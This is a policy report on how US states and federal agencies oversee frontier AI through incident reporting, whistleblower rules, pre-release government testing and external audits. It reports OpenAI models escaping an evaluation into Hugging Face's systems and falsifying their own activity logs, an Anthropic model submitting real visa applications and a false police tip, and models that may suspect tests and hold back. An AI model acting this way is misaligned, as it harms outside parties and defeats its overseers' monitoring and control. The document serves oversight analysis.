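New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law allows officials to forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't list these summaries among the documents they may forward. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.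 Otherwise, a state without its own law may never see them.

This channel's weakness is that a company summarizes its own assessment of its models, and neither law requires it to attach the test results. Officials need enough expertise to notice what a summary leaves out, and New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

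Confidentiality also makes it hard for anyone else to find out whether the companies are filing at all. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Her remark isn't evidence that companies are breaking the law, but if the chair of the responsible committee can't tell whether they are complying, the public can't either.

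New York will at least know which companies to ask, because large developers there must register. They must name their main owners and three contact people, and pay a share of the office's costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that registration has opened. California has no register, so each company works out for itself whether the law covers it.

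### Incident reports

An incident report is the fastest of the regular channels, but only a few kinds of event require one. Both states define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
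- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

Under this definition, if a thief copied all the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to report it only if somebody got hurt. San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers had weakened SB 53's hacking provision, which was stricter in an earlier draft. The list also leaves out near misses, except for some that fit the fourth item.

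The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Neither law requires an analysis of the cause. State officials must review what companies send and publish only anonymized, combined information, so California's first summary may show how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

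New York requires companies to report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but both deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model under test that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even an instant report after discovery would have left most of that delay in place. A reporting deadline does little good without some duty to monitor, and neither state sets a standard for how quickly a company should notice what its models have done.

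### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials what the company has left out. SB 53 protects those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

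The company may not punish employees for speaking up or use a contract to keep them quiet. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and inform directors and officers of the reports every quarter, except those accused in a report.

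Late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger by chance may not be covered, since managing that risk isn't the engineer's job. Older California law protects any employee who reports a legal violation, but it doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. The new law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of New York's act protected whistleblowers but the final version does not. Employees in New York therefore have to rely on general employment law or on a federal statute that wasn't written with AI in mind.

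### Demands for documents, and the Defense Production Act

All four channels depend on someone inside the company deciding what to hand over. A legal demand lets officials choose instead, and the EU AI Office can now make one. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, though the attorney general can investigate. The five-year rule means that unredacted documents should still exist for investigators to examine. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but a letter from individual members is only a request.

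For a little over a year, the federal government had its own standing reporting requirement for AI companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and what red-team testing had found. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

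In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, as President Biden's 2023 executive order had directed. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Critics had doubted that a law about defense supplies could reach commercial AI research, and no court settled the question. When Biden signed the order, few if any models had passed its reporting threshold. The reports went to officials, so outsiders can't judge how much the government learned from them.

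After the 2023 executive order on AI was revoked, the federal government went back to relying on what companies agreed to share. California and New York have partly replaced the order with laws that use the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Those laws are weaker on test results, because they require only summaries, while the order entitled federal officials to the results themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

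In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company saw no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

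Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack first. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible and that it had informed law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI itself hadn't known for some of that time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and realized that its own models were the attacker only when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked. According to Mission Local, however, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

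California officials concluded that the company had not been required to report the breach to them. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. It clearly doesn't fit three of the four items in the law's definition of a reportable incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

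The fourth is less clear. In late August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, done with OpenAI's permission, showing that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deceiving the developer to defeat monitoring. It happened during an evaluation, but the law exempts only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and this one tested hacking. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law does not define. Snow spoke before the findings came out, and his office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

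None of the other California duties would have made the facts public quickly. OpenAI didn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it hadn't released. A quarterly summary might have mentioned the risk, but only officials could have read it. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either, because New York copied California's definition.

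The EU went further with its code of practice, which OpenAI signed. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. It adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation of such an incident, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

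Most of what the public knows about the inside of OpenAI comes from OpenAI and from investigators working on its terms. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation that could cover those questions. Members of Congress demanded key records, with little success.

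The episode changed at least one company's position. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he said this.

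### Washington asks for reports

Federal officials responded in October, after Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents. One of its models was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government about them.

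The SI Force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. The early-warning system that Emil Michael is building is meant to carry these reports. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents.

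The agencies' definition is far broader than the one in state law. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both seem to qualify. The agencies also want to hear about near misses. They advise companies to keep unalterable logs, to reconstruct what the agent did, and to find the root cause before restarting the system.

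The binding state laws cover very little, and the broader federal definition is not binding. It could become binding through state law, because both states allow their offices to accept a federal standard in place of their own incident rules if it is at least as strict and is designed to address catastrophic risk. The standard can be a guidance document. A company that opts for it and then fails to meet it has violated state law. The October practices lack the firm deadlines they would need to qualify, but a later version might qualify.

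A broad definition creates a sorting problem, though. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that by late September AI companies were looking into "tens of thousands" of security incidents, some involving government websites. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed from Axios that most had caused no known real-world harm. The total is a poor measure of danger until someone has separated the trivial cases from the serious ones. An office with a handful of staff couldn't read tens of thousands of reports and might miss the important one. It would need companies to report serious cases by a short deadline and summarize the rest periodically.

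Companies have begun to sort incidents themselves. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Ten months later, OpenAI published one and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to warn one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The public knows little about how they use this agreement, and it does not give governments this information.

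### Models at work before release

Most checks on a frontier model apply when the company releases it. Both state laws require the transparency report when a company "deploys" a model, which they define as making it available to a third party for any purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore run its most capable model internally for months before it has to publish anything about it.

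Using a model internally first lets employees find faults before customers do and switch the model off. But inside the company a model may have access to source code, computing power and the tools for building its successor. An unreleased model can also harm people who have never heard of it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

SB 53 covers internal use and goes further than the voluntary commitments did. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally". It must also address the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this provision to growing concern about AI systems that evade their safety controls. The duty to report incidents also applies to unreleased models.

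However, the law does not define "extensively" or "internal use", so each company decides when a trial has gone far enough to count. Summaries are also due only once a quarter. If a company starts using a model the day after a filing, officials may hear nothing about it for three months, whereas the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted four days. Neither state requires a company simply to report that it is running a new model.

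This matters more as AI takes over more of AI research. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, warns of a point at which AI fully automates that research and progress speeds up sharply. This could happen inside a company before any release, so a government that relied on release-day documents would find out only afterward.

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A more modest addition would be a short confidential notice whenever a developer starts using a model that is clearly more capable than anything it has released. "Clearly more capable" would be hard to define, and the notice would reveal a company's plans to officials. But officials would know when to start asking questions, which they currently have to guess.

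### Secrecy and the case for disclosure

Developers have reasons not to share everything. Test results and training details can help competitors, and a precise description of a security weakness can help an attacker. A government database that collected such descriptions from every developer would itself be worth attacking. An honest incident report also creates legal risk, because it may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove. Hugging Face had much less to lose by being candid in its disclosure because it was a victim.

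However, a failure at one developer is likely to recur at another that never heard about it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that the chief executive wanted details of the breach released so that others in the industry could study them. Insurers, courts, standards writers and legislators also need to know what has gone wrong. Ziosi describes SB 53 largely as a way of producing evidence for future policy, and wants California to make sure that the reports contain enough information about serious incidents.

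The arguments for secrecy apply well to a description of how a company defends its model weights. They apply much less to the fact that a model reached an outside system on a certain date and that the company noticed ten weeks later, because publishing this reveals no trade secret and very little that a hacker could use. Even where secrecy is justified, it is mostly a reason to limit who reads a report and to store it safely, and a poor reason for not telling the government at all.

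Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because it encourages companies to write as little as possible or avoid investigating closely. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. If the protection is too generous, a negligent company could escape responsibility by confessing. A narrower version would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself in court but let them prove the same facts from other records. Companies would still face some risk from reporting, but less than they do now, and people harmed by a model could still sue.

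## Government tests of models before release

Pre-release testing lets government staff examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description of it. The American center CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, do most of this testing, and they need the developer's agreement.

### How a test works

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent in unusual detail. ChatGPT Agent operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf.

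An agreement made the test possible. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, but Meta was not among them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings.

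Next, the developer gives the testers access to the model. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it if somebody later finds a way past the refusal. UK AISI received such a version from OpenAI, along with unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and the internal policies on what they should block. OpenAI could also switch off individual safeguards, which showed the testers how much each one contributed.

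The two institutes looked for different problems. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI used its early access in July to learn how the system was built, and attacked it after release. Its staff found two security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to take over the computer session the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time.

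OpenAI says it fixed those flaws within one business day. It also changed its software or retrained the filters that detect misuse in response to some of the British reports. The public learned about this in September, roughly two months after the launch.

This is about as well as voluntary testing can go. The testers found serious flaws that the company had missed, and the company had strong reasons to fix them quickly. But people were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws, so early access had not been enough to catch them before release.

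### What the published results show

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models. Detailed results are public for only a few. The American and British institutes published two joint reports in late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In April 2026 UK AISI published its results on the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

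| Model | Tester | Test | Result | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | US institute | 40 public hacking puzzles | 32.5% solved | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | UK AISI | Hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice | 36% solved | 29% |
| o1 (2024) | US institute | The same 40 puzzles | 45% solved | 35% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | UK AISI | A simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | 22 steps on average | 16 steps |

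The last column matters most for a decision about release. If a model solves 32.5 percent of the puzzles and one already on the market solves 35 percent, releasing it probably gives hackers little they didn't already have. Mythos Preview, by contrast, completed the whole simulated attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

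None of these reports includes a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The two institutes said in 2024 that their findings were not a judgment on whether a model was safe. They got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most attempts, using publicly known methods. They published this result on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the o1 report came out 13 days after that model's release. Developers can see results earlier, but customers deciding whether to use a model at launch do not yet have the report.

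### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created another route for testing, led by an intelligence agency. Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set it up.

They first had to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides how high a score makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

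1. ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

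The order's clause against a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for one. A later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have given the government up to 90 days to review models before release. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the president as saying the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR, and the final version allows 30. Government officials had reportedly considered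 making the reviews mandatory, but dropped the idea.

The delay changed little else. The signed text is nearly identical to the draft that leaked in May (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war", because the government still sets the standard and helps choose who gets early access.

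Publishing the benchmark's detailed tests of hacking ability could help people build better hacking tools, and developers could train their models to do well, or badly, on a test they had seen. But keeping the benchmark secret means outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats rival companies alike. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold, although the order lets it ask. The firm also expects some foreign developers to hesitate before giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

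The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but had still not published it a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed.

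### Fable 5: withdrawn after release

In June 2026, while officials were still designing the framework, the government intervened in the release of two companies' models. It intervened first with Anthropic, whose model was already on sale.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden hacking abilities.

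At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new. In the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The directive gave no specifics about the security concern, so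 outsiders mostly have Anthropic's account, and Anthropic had a great deal of revenue at stake. Still, the government or a competitor could easily check its claim about other models.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. CAISSI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISSI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let selected American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

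Fable was released after pre-release testing but recalled three days later, partly because officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would probably score low on the first measure. Anthropic has a stake in how the scale is written because it has just lost a product over a jailbreak, but even an imperfect scale would make the government's next decision easier to predict and criticize.

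Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign staff and computing power to help with the tests. These promises go further than the order, which doesn't mention safeguards or computing power. But Anthropic made them when it had just got its most valuable product back, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary.

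### GPT-5.6: limited before release

Two weeks after the Fable directive, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, whereas the Fable directive had come from the Commerce Department.

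OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company's public description of the arrangement differs slightly from its internal one and implies a much smaller concession. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the partners as organizations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI only told the government who they were. But chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026).

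The request may not have been the only cause of the slow start. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT-5.6 had not reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but could not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI said that such thresholds cannot cover every way people might use a model, and that this uncertainty was one reason for a phased release. It might therefore have started with a smaller group even without the request. However, it also wrote that government access of this kind should not become "the long-term default", which suggests that it would not have chosen this form of phased release.

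In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the United States had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The request did not end British testing, since UK AISI tested a pre-release version of at least one later model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. But if UK AISI has to wait for the US review and the launch date stays the same, it has less time to test.

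The known effects of government testing and review on releases look like this:

| Model | What the government did | What the developer did | Legal order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Reported two security flaws | Fixed them within a business day | No |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Barred foreign nationals from using it | Withdrew it for everyone and added a filter | Yes |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | The same, then cleared selected US organizations | Withdrew it, then restored access for those organizations | Yes |
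| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Asked for a limited release | Started with about 20 approved companies | No |

### Has approval become necessary in practice?

Developers have clearly limited and changed releases because of the government, but it is harder to say whether they now need its approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, seems to suggest that they do. It says that a Senate bill that would require approval before release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", but it makes this remark in passing and doesn't argue for it.

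The Fable case is the strongest evidence on their side. It showed developers that the government can take a model off the market within days, on evidence it doesn't have to publish. A sensible company would want some assurance from officials before its next launch, whatever the order says about licensing. OpenAI's explanation fits this reading, since it accepted the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability". The government supported a wider launch "barring any concerns" during further testing. If a company waits while officials look for concerns and launches once they have none, the process works much like an approval.

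Officials can also put pressure on developers that refuse the tests. Campus Technology lists government contracts, research funding and export controls among the ways to do this. If companies were expected to take part in the tests to win federal contracts, the largest developers might have little commercial choice. Ropes & Gray also describes reputational pressure, because a company that stays out of a voluntary scheme has to explain why once most others have joined.

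However, all the clear cases come from a few weeks in June 2026, before the framework existed, and OpenAI described its arrangement as a short-term step. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, cited the American review, but *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this review is voluntary and explicitly not a clearance. A company may take part in a review out of fear or because it finds the tests useful, and a model that is reviewed and then released on schedule is consistent with both.

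The export control directive was also a clumsy substitute for a power to block releases. It applied only to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could in principle have kept selling to Americans. No court has ruled on whether export law can be used this way. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", though he thinks a government should be able to recall dangerous models.

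A delay alone doesn't prove government pressure, because developers have their own security reasons for waiting. OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in September 2026 following widespread security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). A careful company might do that without a government request.

The pressure doesn't reach every developer, either. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable was off the market, and CAISSI could only assess it afterward. A true licensing system would have the same problem with foreign models, but it would at least apply to every American developer on the same terms.

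No developer is known to have launched a strong hacking model over the government's objection, though such a case would be the most informative. Since June 2026, launching a closed American model with exceptional hacking ability against the government's wishes has looked too risky to try, so approval is close to necessary for such models. There is little evidence that other models need it. Calling this "licensing" is slightly misleading, because an applicant for a license normally knows the criteria, gets a decision by a deadline and can appeal. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what appeal a developer would have. Anthropic, after losing access to its own product, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

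### What the tests can miss

Time is the most basic constraint. The order allows 30 days at most, and the American and British institutes said in 2024 that they had worked with limited time and resources. More time helps, but failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that there isn't one. After all those hours of testing on Fable's safeguards, Amazon's researchers still found the method that led to its recall. Their discovery may have been minor, but a later one could be more serious. A developer can also change a model or its safeguards after the test, in which case the results describe something slightly different from what customers get.

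Testers also depend on what the developer shares, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI can demand internal documents, a version of the model without safeguards, or any access at all. The developer has some influence over which models the government sees, since Anthropic's new promise covers only those that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The company is best placed to judge which ones do. Developers have so far cooperated a good deal, and they gain free expert testing and goodwill, but a company that expected an embarrassing result would have the most reason to offer less.

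Government tests cover few risks. CAISI concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and the June order covers only hacking. Officials can defend the focus on hacking because it is the danger they can currently measure best and the one that models have most clearly demonstrated. But a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model under the order.

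The order also ties government access to a release, so it leaves out internal use, such as the evaluation in which an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into Hugging Face. A 30-day review before release might not have started by then. The framework also reportedly excludes open models. Neither the developer nor the government can take back an open model once people have downloaded it, so a test before release is more useful than any test afterward.

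The testers have no power to act, even if they clearly find danger. CAISI can report to the developer and share what it knows with a group of national security experts from other agencies, and UK AISI can advise British ministers. Someone else would have to persuade the company or find a law to use, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Several members of Congress want to make testing mandatory, and some of their bills would add a power to block a release.

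The last limit is that models may suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Such an evaluation might check, for example, whether a model stays within the limits of a task. Testers who see good behavior from a suspicious model can't be sure it would behave the same way in ordinary use, although the figure doesn't show that suspicion made this model behave better.

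Tests of ability are less affected by this, because a model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A low score is harder to interpret, since a model could in principle hold back. Pre-release tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

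## Outside auditors paid by the company

Government testers mainly examine models, and they see only what a developer agrees to show them. An external auditor is a person or firm outside the company that checks the developer's safety claims against a standard. The auditor can examine the whole company, including models it never releases. The developer usually hires and pays the auditor, as companies do with the accountants who check their books.

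Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Many of them work for organizations that test or audit AI systems and would gain from more auditing, but they are frank about what an audit can miss.

### How an audit would run

An auditor needs a standard to judge a company against, which can come from a law, an industry norm or the company's own safety framework. The field has not yet agreed on detailed criteria, so much of the standard comes from the company's own rules. For example, if a developer says it never releases a model until its biosecurity team has finished testing and signed off, an auditor can check whether the company followed that rule, but may have little basis for saying the rule is too weak.

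The auditor and the company also have to agree on the scope. If the contract covers only the main chatbot, the auditor may correctly report that the team approved it, and never learn that a business customer received a special version that hadn't been through the tests. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to mistake a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. They therefore want auditors to examine all of a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

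To check compliance with the sign-off rule, the auditor would need access to the test results, the release checklist, the records of who approved the release, and the staff involved. The company can protect its secrets by having auditors work in its offices on monitored computers. Companies negotiating a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", whose members may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

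The auditor then gathers evidence by repeating some of the biosecurity tests, checking that customers are using the model the team tested, and asking staff what happens when a launch date is close. If the company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Finally, the auditor writes an opinion. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, but it may not rewrite the conclusions. Under the plan, the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. The public gets a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

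A model test checks something narrower than an audit does, such as whether a model can write a working cyberattack. Auditors use these tests as evidence, but they also need to know what the company does with the results. Outsiders who tested OpenAI's released products in June 2026 would have learned little about how well the company had sealed off its internal hacking evaluations, one of which led to the Hugging Face breach the next month. An auditor whose scope included internal use could have asked about this, but might still have missed the weakness.

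### Four grades of assurance

The word "audited" can describe anything from three weeks with one chatbot to years of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Grade | What the auditor gets | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks with one system, some internal documents and a few interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem with this system | The company may not follow its own documents, or may have other models that the auditor never heard of |
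| AAL-2, moderate | Months of access to internal records, staff in several departments, and models without their safeguards | In the cases the auditor sampled, the company did what it says it does | Problems outside the sample, or sustained deception |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models, training data and major decisions | The company is very unlikely to be hiding a serious safety gap or a major training run | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
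| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The auditors would quickly catch even a company determined to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The highest grade is meant for situations where nobody will make that assumption, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

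A high grade means that the auditor is confident in its conclusions, even if it concludes that the company's safeguards are poor. An auditor's opinion can go out of date within days if the company changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

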